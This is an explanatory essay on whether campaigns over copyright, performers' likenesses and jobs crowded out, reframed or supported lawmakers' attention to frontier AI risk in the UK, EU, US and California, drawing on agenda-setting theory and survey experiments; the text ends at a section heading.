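# How copyright, creative-sector and labour campaigns affected lawmakers' attention to frontier AI risk

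## Who was asking lawmakers for what on AI?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music, video or computer code on request. Developers train it on enormous collections of existing material, much of which other people made and own. Most of the public first encountered it in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Over the next two years, lawmakers in the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States had to decide what, if anything, to do about the technology.

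Much of the pressure on lawmakers over AI came from long-established interest groups, namely record labels, publishers, newspapers, performers' unions and trade union federations. They wanted to protect their works, their voices and faces, and their jobs. A newer and smaller set of researchers, nonprofits and company heads feared catastrophic harm from the most capable models. Their proposals, such as mandatory testing, safety plans and incident reporting, make up the frontier-risk agenda.

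Frontier risk and the campaigns over copyright, likeness and jobs reached lawmakers in the same months. Lawmakers can give serious attention to only a few issues at a time, a short list that political scientists call the legislative agenda. The campaigns may have crowded out frontier risk, so that it received less attention than it otherwise would have. They may have reframed the subject, so that a lawmaker who heard "AI problem" thought of unpaid authors instead of machines beyond control. Or they may have supported work on frontier risk by bringing it votes, allies, publicity or legal text. The effect may differ between London and California.

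### The established coalitions

On 16 March 2023, more than 40 organisations launched the Human Artistry Campaign at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas. The member list in RIAA's *Human Artistry Campaign Launches, Announces AI Principles* (2023) gives a fair picture of who was already organised. The RIAA, the trade body of the American record labels, joined alongside music publishers, songwriters' societies, the Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers and the News Media Alliance. Labour members included SAG-AFTRA, the union of American screen actors and broadcasters, the American Federation of Musicians, and the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions. The players' associations of baseball, American football and ice hockey also joined, since athletes have likenesses to protect too.

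The campaign's seven principles were fairly friendly to AI, and began by citing piano rolls and drum machines as proof that musicians had always taken up new tools. The campaign wanted developers to get permission and pay for every protected work used in training, including works used to train a model they had acquired from someone else, and to keep complete records of what they used. It wanted anyone copying a performer's voice or likeness to get consent and pay fairly. It asked governments to create no new copyright exemptions for AI and to give creators a say in policymaking. None of the seven principles concerned weapons, accidents or loss of control.

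In Britain the argument centred on the text and data mining exception, a rule that lets someone copy protected works for computational analysis, including AI training, without the rightsholder's permission. The Creators' Rights Alliance, whose member groups represent over 500,000 British creators, said in a 2024 letter that they did not authorise any use of their work to train or run AI models without a specific licence. CEPIC's *Creative Rights In AI Coalition Calls On Government To Protect Copyright* (2024) records that publishers, music businesses, photographers, authors and unions formed the coalition on 16 December 2024, the day before the government opened a consultation on the subject. A year later the coalition, which by then had over 70 members, told a House of Lords committee that ministers should rule out any new exception and that Parliament should oblige AI firms to disclose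 how they scrape material from the web and which individual works they train on. It also asked that firms offering a model in Britain be required to train it in line with British copyright law, wherever the training takes place.

News publishers also complained that readers who get their news from AI summaries do not visit newspapers' sites, so the papers lose subscriptions and advertising. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, treated this as a plausible route to real losses.

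Actors and musicians cared at least as much about the digital replica, a realistic computer-generated copy of a person's voice or likeness. On this issue their opponent could be an employer as easily as an AI company, which made film studios awkward allies. No studio or studio association was among the Human Artistry Campaign's founding members. Studios owned copyrights and so shared the creators' complaint against AI developers, but they also employed writers and actors, who were demanding limits on AI from them in a dispute that led to the Hollywood strikes of 2023. *Dream machine* (2026), a book on the creative economy, treats the alliance of creators and studios as the strongest political asset the creative industries have had this century. That may overstate how united the creative industries were, since the same book reports that in May 2026 Robert Kyncl, the head of Warner Music Group,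 complained that "AI resistance" was holding the music business back. A label with a large catalogue to license can profit from AI in ways that a session singer cannot.

Unions outside entertainment wanted protection against being replaced by AI and a say in how employers introduce it. They sought some of this directly from employers. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) cites the Writers Guild of America, which negotiated terms on AI in scriptwriting through collective bargaining, and a growing push by unions for rules on AI in workplaces generally.

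### The frontier-risk side

Six days after the launch in Austin, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories, eventually 31,810 of them, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter is best known for its warning about losing control of civilisation, but the signatories also asked, as a union official might have, whether society should automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones".

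Three weeks after the letter, the Future of Life Institute turned it into a policy programme, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). It called for accredited outside auditors to test and certify powerful general-purpose systems before release. Developers would need a full risk assessment before using large amounts of computing power. Each country would set up an AI agency and keep records of safety incidents. Developers would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm their systems caused even if no one proved carelessness. The paper also covered model leaks, public funding for safety research, and standards for identifying AI-generated content.

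On 30 May 2023 another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Meta's leaders had not signed. The statement proposed no policy, which probably helped because company heads could sign it without accepting an auditor or a moratorium.

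Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, names others on this side: research nonprofits, the British and American government AI safety institutes, laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, grantmakers and a few university centres. Thorstad is a sceptical philosopher who argues that the leading arguments for expecting AI systems to seize power do not establish their conclusion. The experts and institutions on his list had money and access, but they had no mass membership to call out on strike and no catalogue of songs to withhold.

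The requests became more specific as governments took an interest. Before the British summit on AI safety in November 2023, the Future of Life Institute (2023) asked governments to adapt their liability laws, plan a global agency for advanced AI, and have companies share information with a new British task force. In June 2024 the Future of Life Institute (2024) answered a US Senate policy paper with recommendations on testing, liability and computer chips. Its response also included chapters on deepfakes and watermarking, issues close to performers' demands.

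Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination by automated systems, fit on neither side. Many of them objected to the pause letter because they thought it drew attention to speculative dangers and away from damage that companies were already doing. This is also a crowding-out claim, but here frontier risk is the issue that crowds out others. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, think the dispute has become a false choice. They find that the supposed camps overlap, disagree internally and back many of the same policies, and that both doubt whether technology companies take responsibility seriously.

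### How one model raises both complaints

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes how developers prepare material for training. They collect it, largely by downloading it from the web, then convert it, filter it and move it to fast storage. Each step makes copies. Most commenters to the office accepted, or did not dispute, that this copying falls under the copyright owner's right to control reproduction. The dispute in the United States is over whether the copying is "fair use", which needs no permission.

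A language model is trained to predict the next word in a text. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. The developer runs a text through it, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, based on the words so far. A training program compares those probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. For example, after "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of", the program adjusts the weights to make "foolishness", the word Dickens wrote, more likely. The program repeats this across millions or billions of documents.

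AI companies and news publishers disagreed over whether a model's finished weights contain the works it was trained on. OpenAI and Google told the U.S. Copyright Office that the weights hold only statistical relationships. News publishers replied with examples of models reproducing text almost word for word. Meta cited a study in which one model had memorised about one per cent of its training data, but that is still a lot of text, because the dataset held over 200 million documents. The office concluded that the answer depends on the model. Where a model can reproduce a work that the user has not supplied, there is a strong argument that copying the weights also copies the work.

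The safety complaint arises from the same process. Researchers found that with more weights, data and computing power, a model trained only to predict the next word becomes competent at many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. Some of those tasks are dangerous. A model that writes working code can help write malware, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Biosecurity researchers object to what someone could do with a model, whereas novelists object to the use of their work to train it.

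The two complaints also overlap on training data. When developers filter a dataset, they can remove pirated books and instructions for making pathogens at the same stage. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition argues that openness about training data would help safety testing as well as rightsholders, which seems right if the law requires disclosure. Without that requirement, lawsuits have the opposite effect. The *International AI Safety Report* found that fear of copyright claims discourages developers from revealing what they trained on, which makes independent safety research harder.

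### How a bill gets onto the agenda

The UK government controls most of the House of Commons' time, so a bill rarely becomes law without a minister's support. Ministers announce their programme in the King's Speech, and on a contested subject the department in charge usually consults the public before legislating. Outside groups can respond to the consultation, give evidence to committees of either House, or persuade members of the Lords to amend a bill the government needs.

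In **Brussels**, only the European Commission can propose laws, with few exceptions. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, each draft amendments and then negotiate a common text. The Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes how ChatGPT caught policymakers in the middle of this process. Anyone with a new demand then had to try to change a bill already under negotiation.

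**Washington.** Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, but most bills never get out of committee. Committee chairs choose which ones get a hearing and a vote, and party leaders choose which reach the floor. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to get past a filibuster. The judiciary committees have long handled copyright, but no committee was responsible for AI as a whole, so a group of senators held a series of "Insight Forums" and published a roadmap in May 2024.

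California matters because so many AI companies are based there. In Sacramento, a state legislator takes each bill through policy and spending committees in two chambers, often with an outside organisation as its official sponsor. The governor then signs or vetoes it. Overrides are very rare, so lobbying in the last weeks focuses on the governor.

The main events of the period were these:

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
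- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter.
- **2 May 2023:** Hollywood's writers go on strike; the actors follow in July and settle in November.
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety releases the extinction statement.
- **1–2 November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- **9 December 2023:** EU negotiators reach a provisional deal on the AI Act.
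- **21 May 2024:** The Council gives the AI Act its final approval; it enters into force in August.

### People on more than one side

The clearest overlap came in California in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most advanced models to take precautions against disaster. More than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainment figures urged him to sign it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024). SAG-AFTRA and several other unions also supported the bill. One group of organisations asked in the same letter for both SB 1047 and a bill on disclosing training data.

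AI companies are even harder to classify. Some are members of the British creators' coalition. Anthropic's chief executive signed the extinction statement, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. In the Future of Life Institute's April 2023 paper, Emad Mostaque, the founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, supported a pause "for the good of everyone". Artists had by then already brought a class action against his company. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) describes the suit as alleging mass infringement through training without consent.

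## What do models of agenda-setting predict when AI issues compete?

A union that wanted limits on digital replicas could also support a frontier safety bill, but it is harder to say whether lawmakers had time for both. Political scientists were studying versions of this problem long before generative AI. They use the term agenda-setting for the process by which issues gain or lose lawmakers' attention. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, separates the question of why only some problems reach a government's agenda from the question of why governments never adopt some of the policies that get there. Most theories of agenda-setting address the first question. A governor's veto of a bill that passed both chambers falls under the second, because the bill had already received plenty of attention.

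### Limited time and attention

The basic argument that one issue can crowd out another comes from the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk 1988) treats public attention as a scarce resource for which problems compete in "arenas" such as the news media and legislatures. Each arena has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems it can handle at once. *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Maratea 2008) notes that a legislature's limits include the number of hearings its committees can hold. If a legislature can hold only a fixed number of hearings on AI, each one on voice cloning leaves one fewer for model testing. Hilgartner and Bosk also thought that a problem needs sustained drama to keep its place, which favours a strike or a lawsuit over a danger that has not yet happened. But their arenas affect one another.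 A newspaper story can prompt a hearing, which produces more stories, so attention to one AI problem could build attention to AI as a whole.

Jian-Hua Zhu, a communication scholar, made the stricter claim in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992) that agenda-setting is a zero-sum process, in which one issue can rise only if another falls. Interest groups can raise many issues, the news media have room for fewer, and government has room for fewer still. Zhu distinguished the issues an individual policymaker cares about from those that government as a whole decides to act on. A senator can follow both copyright and biosecurity, but the Senate has to rank them when it sets a budget or a legislative timetable.

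Zhu turned this into an equation about public concern. Let P be the share of the public most concerned about one issue and Q the share most concerned about a rival issue. Let M and N be the numbers of news stories about the first issue and its rival. With a single rival, the change in P from one week to the next is:

ΔP = (b × M × Q) − (c × N × P)

Every figure on the right-hand side comes from the previous week, and b and c measure how strongly coverage moves people. The first term is recruitment, where stories about the issue attract people who had worried about the rival. The second is defection, where stories about the rival draw people away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of people worry most about an AI catastrophe and 30% about AI and creative work. The papers run 10 stories on catastrophe and 40 on creative work, and b and c are both 0.01. Recruitment adds 3 percentage points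 and defection removes 8, so concern about catastrophe drops to 15%.

Zhu tested the model on the three problems that most worried Americans between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession. The data came from 16 national polls, the front page of the *New York Times* and the evening news on three television networks. Deficit news reduced concern about the war roughly as much as war news reduced concern about the deficit. Contrary to the theory, news about the deficit or the war increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters speculated about the damage to the economy.

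Zhu counted four of the six relationships as competitive, but only two of those four were statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance), as were both of the relationships that went against the theory. This is fairly weak evidence for a zero-sum rule, and the study measured public concern, which may differ from what lawmakers do. The recession result also suggests that creators could unintentionally help the frontier-risk side. If stories about stolen novels lead people to distrust AI companies, those people may become more receptive to warnings about catastrophe.

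In *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, Peng and Zhu (2022) studied American public concerns from 1958 to 2020 and still described it as an open question whether issues mostly compete or cooperate. Competition can also occur within a single subject. In *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, Jang and Park (2017) tracked four months of tweets, blogs and online news after the 2014 Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea, and found that attention to one target of blame displaced attention to another. Complaints about AI could compete in the same way, though creators and safety researchers often complain about the same companies.

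### Attention can fade without a rival

Attention to frontier risk could fall for reasons unrelated to copyright. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs proposed that public interest in a domestic problem tends to pass through five stages, which *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) sets out before testing the idea. In the first stage, the problem exists but the public takes little notice. The second is "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", and in the third the public realises what progress would cost. Interest gradually declines in the fourth. In the fifth, the "post-problem" stage, the problem gets more attention than it had at the start but less than at its height.

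If AI followed the pattern Downs described, alarm would surge after ChatGPT and the pause letter, then decline as lawmakers learned what mandatory testing might cost companies and governments. Downs also thought that new issues help push out old ones, but learning about the costs could by itself produce much of the decline. So if frontier risk lost attention in 2024, the actors' and publishers' campaigns might have coincided with the decline without causing it.

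Downs relied on his impression of environmental politics. Peters and Hogwood looked for the cycle in records of 2,071 occasions when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between March 1933 and July 1982. Almost every policy area had a peak decade, and the peaks came at different times. Where a comparison was possible, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak than before it. New agencies have staff and clients with reasons to defend them, so some of the work continues when public interest drops.

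Reorganisation is a crude measure, because an agency can change its name and departments without changing its policy. The finding is still useful here because Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes during the first wave of concern, and an institute can keep testing models even when no committee is holding hearings about them.

Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) argued in *AIDS in the 1980s* that competition between issues drives the changes in attention that Downs's issue-attention cycle describes. If they are right, concern about frontier AI risk could rise and fall as Downs described and still have been crowded out by other issues.

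### How a new subject opens room for several proposals

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives more reason to expect several AI issues to rise together. Kingdon divided policymaking into three "streams", which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise as problems, policies and politics. Officials come to see a condition as a problem. Specialists meanwhile develop proposals, sometimes for years before anyone asks for them. Elections, public mood and interest-group pressure change what politicians are willing to do. When the politics are favourable, advocates have a short time, called a policy window, in which they can join a problem to a proposal.

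According to Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, a policy window can open when there is a new problem, a change of government or a change in the national mood. It may close because the crisis passes, people think the problem has gone away, or no single solution emerges. ChatGPT opened a window for almost anyone with a proposal about AI. The established coalitions and the Future of Life Institute had proposals ready within months.

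An open policy window can carry more than one proposal, especially if lawmakers are already working on a large bill. Adding a paragraph on training data to a bill about model testing takes much less effort than passing a separate act. The two issues then advance or stall together because they share a bill, which is called linkage. But each addition may bring new opponents. Too many proposals may also leave lawmakers without an agreed solution, in which case no group gains much while the window is open. Kingdon's theory is hard to refute because it fits all these outcomes and because analysts often identify a window only after a law has passed.

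Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones focused more on how people understand a subject, which they called its policy image. The proposal for their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* opens with nuclear power. Baumgartner and Jones (1991) recall in *The Politics of Disequilibrium* that in 1955 Americans expected nuclear power to make electricity "too cheap to meter". Two decades later its image had changed, and they thought of it as dangerous and somehow devious.

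A new image of a subject can move it to a new venue, an institution with the power to decide it, such as a committee, ministry, court or state legislature. Advocates who lose in one venue often look for a friendlier one. If lawmakers see AI as a copyright problem, it belongs with the judiciary committees in Congress, which have less reason to study biological weapons. Baumgartner and Jones's theory therefore more readily predicts that the creators' campaigns would change how lawmakers see AI than that they would simply reduce the time spent on frontier risk. The campaigns could change which committee feels responsible for AI and which witnesses it invites.

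They also expected sudden change. Political leaders cannot watch everything, so most policy stays with specialists who change it gradually. When leaders do turn to a subject, they may question the whole basis of existing policy. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* traces both the long quiet periods and the abrupt reversals to the same limit on governments' attention. Under this theory, a steady number of frontier-risk hearings over a year or two would be a poor guide to the number in the following year.

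### Who organises, and who joins in

The established coalitions had an advantage before the first hearing. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a licensing rule would be worth £10 million a year to each of five publishers, and a safety rule would be worth £1 a year to each of 50 million people. Both rules would be worth £50 million a year in total. Each publisher has good reason to pay for a lobbyist, but hardly any of the 50 million people do, since each would benefit from the safety rule even if they hadn't helped to win it.

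Olson thought that large groups could overcome this problem by offering members extra benefits, such as a union's legal help, or by making membership compulsory. A member with a large enough stake might also pay for the whole effort. Wealthy grantmakers come close to doing this for frontier risk, so the imbalance is smaller than one would first expect from the theory. AI companies have concentrated stakes too, so Olson's argument explains why they would organise against both campaigns, but it does little to explain how a copyright campaign affects a safety campaign.

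It also has trouble explaining why people campaign against catastrophes when success would protect them no more than anyone else. Paul Sabatier's theory gives beliefs a larger role. He assumed that people enter politics to turn their beliefs into action, and that material interests alone do not explain what they do. In this theory, an advocacy coalition brings together officials, researchers and interest-group leaders. According to *Advocacy Coalitions*, its members share basic values and assumptions about what causes a problem, and they coordinate over time.

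By that definition, the alliance between film studios and actors over copyright looks rather weak, given their dispute over digital replicas. Creators and safety researchers both want outside limits on AI companies, but they disagree about the main harm and often about its cause. Sabatier's theory suggests that the two groups would occasionally write joint letters but that few members would really change their views. The evidence from 2022 to 2024 can test this only partly, because the theory in *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change* (Sabatier, 1988) was meant to explain change over a decade or more.

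In *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider built a theory of politics around the idea that the losing side in a private dispute has reason to bring in more people, while the winning side prefers to keep it private. The frontier-risk groups had no mass membership, so they had much to gain from involving famous actors and large unions. But newcomers bring their own grievances and may change what the dispute is about.

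Schattschneider called the struggle over which dispute should dominate politics the "conflict of conflicts". He pointed out that dividing the same electorate along different lines gives people different allies and opponents. Lawmakers could also divide the people who care about AI in different ways. A division between AI companies and everyone their products affect puts novelists, unions and safety researchers on the same side. A division between the United States and China may put a film studio on the same side as an AI laboratory. Schattschneider's theory predicts support for frontier-risk bills if the first division persists, and much less if the second replaces it.

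### Where the predictions conflict

The theories disagree most about whether capacity is fixed. Zhu noted that 24-hour news had greatly expanded coverage, but doubted that it had increased the number of issues the public could follow. Even when surveys let people name as many problems as they liked, respondents named no more than four or five on average. Maratea found that blogs gave people raising social problems more capacity than traditional arenas did. Legislatures can also make some room, as the US Senate did with its Insight Forums. If the number of AI hearings doubles, the room for AI was not fixed, though time for debate and votes in the full chamber may still be short.

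Separate venues further weaken the case for crowding out. A judiciary committee that spends a morning on voice cloning takes no time from a commerce committee discussing model testing. If each issue has its own committee, staff and expert witnesses, both can gain attention without affecting each other. They are more likely to compete later, when bills from many committees need the same floor time, minister or governor's signature. In Britain they could compete before a bill exists, when ministers choose their programme. So even if the issues received attention independently in committee hearings, they may still have competed for a place in a legislative programme.

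The models also conflict over publicity. By Olson's reasoning, organised rightsholders have their greatest advantage in negotiations that outsiders do not follow. Schattschneider would expect that advantage to shrink once the wider public joins in. A campaign by film stars could therefore help frontier risk gain lawmakers' attention in a public fight over a bill, while the same stars' trade bodies and unions press for something else in private meetings with officials.

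### Measuring attention share

One simple way to compare issues is by attention share, which is the number of hearings on an issue divided by the total number of hearings. The same calculation works for parliamentary questions or bills. Here is an invented example for one legislature over two years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All hearings on AI | 40 | 100 |
| Hearings on frontier risk | 10 | 15 |
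| Frontier risk's share of AI hearings | 25% | 15% |

Frontier risk's share of attention fell by ten percentage points, but it had five more hearings than before, so a campaigner could truthfully report either a decline or a 50% increase. The change in share also depends on the total used. If the legislature held 1,000 hearings on all subjects in each year, frontier risk's share of them rose from 1% to 1.5%. Peters and Hogwood found a similar mismatch in the federal records, where a policy area's busiest period was usually, but not always, the period when it had its largest share of government activity.

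A falling share of hearings does not prove that other AI issues crowded out frontier risk. The share falls whenever hearings on those issues grow faster than hearings on frontier risk, even if no committee had to choose between them. Showing crowding out would require knowing how many hearings frontier risk would have had without the other campaigns, a counterfactual that nobody can observe.

In the example, we can't tell from the hearing records whether the campaigns reduced or increased the number of frontier-risk hearings, because we don't know how many the legislature would have held in the second year if creators and unions had stayed silent. If it would have held 25, the campaigns reduced the number by ten. If it would have held 15, they had no effect. It might also have held only 11, because the actors' campaign first interested some committee chairs in AI, in which case the campaigns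 added four.

Hearing counts are a rough measure of attention because one hearing can cover deepfakes, job losses and loss of control, and its title gives little idea of how long members spent on each. In Congress, bills are a weaker sign of attention than hearings, since a member can introduce one without anyone else having to discuss it. Counting questions or minutes of testimony is more precise, but researchers still have to decide whether a question about a voice-cloning scam concerns performers, fraud or AI safety.

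### What a time-series test would add

Researchers can get somewhat closer to cause and effect by looking at the order of events. A lagged time-series test asks whether attention to one issue in an earlier period helps predict attention to another in a later one. A simple monthly version would be:

F(t) = a + b × F(t−1) + c × C(t−1) + d × X(t−1) + error

F(t) is the number of frontier-risk hearings this month, and F(t−1) is last month's number. C counts hearings on the established coalitions' issues (copyright, likenesses and jobs), and X stands for other possible influences, such as the release of a powerful model. The test estimates a, b, c and d from the records, and c is the figure of interest. If c were −0.2, five extra hearings on those issues in one month would go with one fewer frontier-risk hearing in the next. A positive c would be consistent with support. The researcher should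 also test the reverse, whether frontier-risk hearings come before changes in C.

The test should use the number of hearings on each issue, not its share of the total. One issue's share can rise only if another's falls, which could make any two issues appear to compete. The test should also include competing issues and major events, because leaving them out can distort the result. Zhu's preliminary test found that models with only one issue overstated the effect of news coverage on public concern by 30% to 78%.

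Even a well-designed test may not show what caused a hearing. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) applied such methods to American discussion of AI from 2017 to 2019 and cautioned that they can only "nod towards causation". A new AI model might prompt a copyright hearing within weeks and a safety hearing months later, without the first causing the second. Committees also plan ahead, so a hearing may reflect a decision made in an earlier month.

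The years 2022 to 2024 provide only 36 monthly observations, many of them probably zero. The Hollywood writers' strike began in May 2023, the same month the extinction statement was published, so a monthly count puts both in the same period. With so little data, failing to find an effect would be weak evidence that none existed.

For these reasons, records of particular decisions may be more informative than hearing totals. They might show that a committee dropped a planned session on model testing to make room for one on copyright. A minister might say that a dispute with musicians has delayed a wider AI bill, although politicians sometimes give a convenient reason instead of the real one. It also helps to compare a legislature that faced a strong creators' campaign with a similar one that did not. Such evidence can't establish how much attention lawmakers would have paid to frontier AI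 risk without the campaigns, but it makes some answers less plausible.

Several effects can occur in the same place. Actors might win votes for a safety bill while leading some lawmakers to think of AI mainly as a threat to performers. The following signs would help tell the effects apart:

| Effect | What one should observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | After the other campaigns grow, frontier-risk hearings or bills fall, or grow more slowly than in similar places. Officials postpone frontier-risk work to make time for copyright, likenesses or jobs. | Frontier-risk work keeps its earlier pace, or its decline began before the campaigns grew. Records show that officials delayed it for another reason, such as opposition from AI companies. |
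| Reframing | Lawmakers who once spoke of catastrophe begin to describe AI mainly as unpaid use of works or lost jobs. AI bills move to committees that handle those subjects. | The same lawmakers keep their earlier concern and add a new one. The committees and their witnesses stay the same. |
| Support | Creators' groups or unions lobby for frontier-risk bills, and lawmakers change votes or adopt legal text as a result. | Endorsements change no votes or text, or the groups ask lawmakers to deal with their own issue first. |
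| Linkage | Both issues appear in one bill, and a dispute over one part speeds up or delays the other. | Lawmakers separate the parts easily, or pass one while the other waits. |
| Independence | Different committees and staff handle the issues, and a rise or fall in one does not regularly come before a change in the other. | Both need the same floor time, minister or staff, and officials choose between them. |

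## Does concern about one AI risk reduce concern about another?

Copyright can crowd out frontier risk only if the two compete for the same limited attention. Most research on such competition between AI risks examines the opposite complaint, made by AI ethics researchers, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

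The complaint soon reached Parliament. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. But the committee responsible would not rule out catastrophe.

The complaint and the crowding-out claim both assume that attention to one AI risk reduces attention to another. Evidence against the complaint therefore makes crowding out somewhat less likely, but doesn't rule it out, because an issue with a well-organised campaign could draw attention away from a weaker one even if the weaker one could never do the reverse.

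### The distraction argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rewrote the complaint as a formal argument and then criticised it. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the critics are not neutral. In their version, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
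2. Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy and argue for self-regulation.
3. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from the harms AI causes today. If both premises are true, talk of existential risk is a distraction.

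Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. They argue that executives were influential long before anyone asked them about extinction, and that companies in other industries, such as tobacco, usually played down risks. They found little evidence that AI companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. A company that frightened the public about its own product would also invite regulation.

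California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses.

They also reject the second premise, because rules for today's systems may make catastrophe less likely too. But they concede some trade-offs. Someone worried about present harms might want developers to focus on removing biased and toxic text from training data, while some accounts of existential risk imply that this would achieve little.

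Their reply on legislation is the weakest. The deepfake bills show that politicians were still acting on present harms, but we don't know how many such bills they would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. California's record also fits the reverse argument, that a governor who has just signed several bills on present harms feels less pressure to sign one on catastrophe.

Applied to creators, the reverse argument would be that campaigns over copyright, likenesses and jobs lead newspapers and officials to discuss those subjects more, so lawmakers write bills about them and neglect catastrophic risk. The doubtful step, as in the original argument, is the last one, that lawmakers neglect the other AI risk. They might make time for the new bills by neglecting something unrelated to AI.

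### Experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on individual readers in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

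In each experiment, one group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introductory text. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would see different content in a similar tone.

The article focuses on participants' ratings of capability (how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem), likelihood (the chance of the problem happening within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did happen). Hoes and Gilardi added the likelihood and impact questions in May because they realised that the capability question might conflate the two.

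The headlines about existential risk did affect readers. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Hoes and Gilardi estimated these effects of the existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted P-value |
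|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so they adjusted the P-values upwards.

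Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only one is statistically significant. The one negative estimate, a fall in perceived impact in May, narrowly missed significance. It hints at distraction, but the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

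Understanding the creators' campaigns would require testing the opposite effect, whether reading about present harms makes people less worried about catastrophe. The experiments could have tested this, since one group read only about immediate harms and also rated existential risks. Hoes and Gilardi plotted the June ratings for every group but reported no estimate of this effect. Their data are public, so someone else could calculate it.

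The two effects might well differ. In June, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. A few headlines about extinction may not be enough to shift a firmly held concern, whereas participants' weaker concern about catastrophe may be easier to displace. The article also covers only some of the established coalitions' complaints, as it discusses harms such as job losses, misinformation and bias, but not copyright.

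Most importantly, the rating scales let participants give both kinds of risk ten out of ten, whereas a committee chair with limited time has to choose between them.

### When people have to choose

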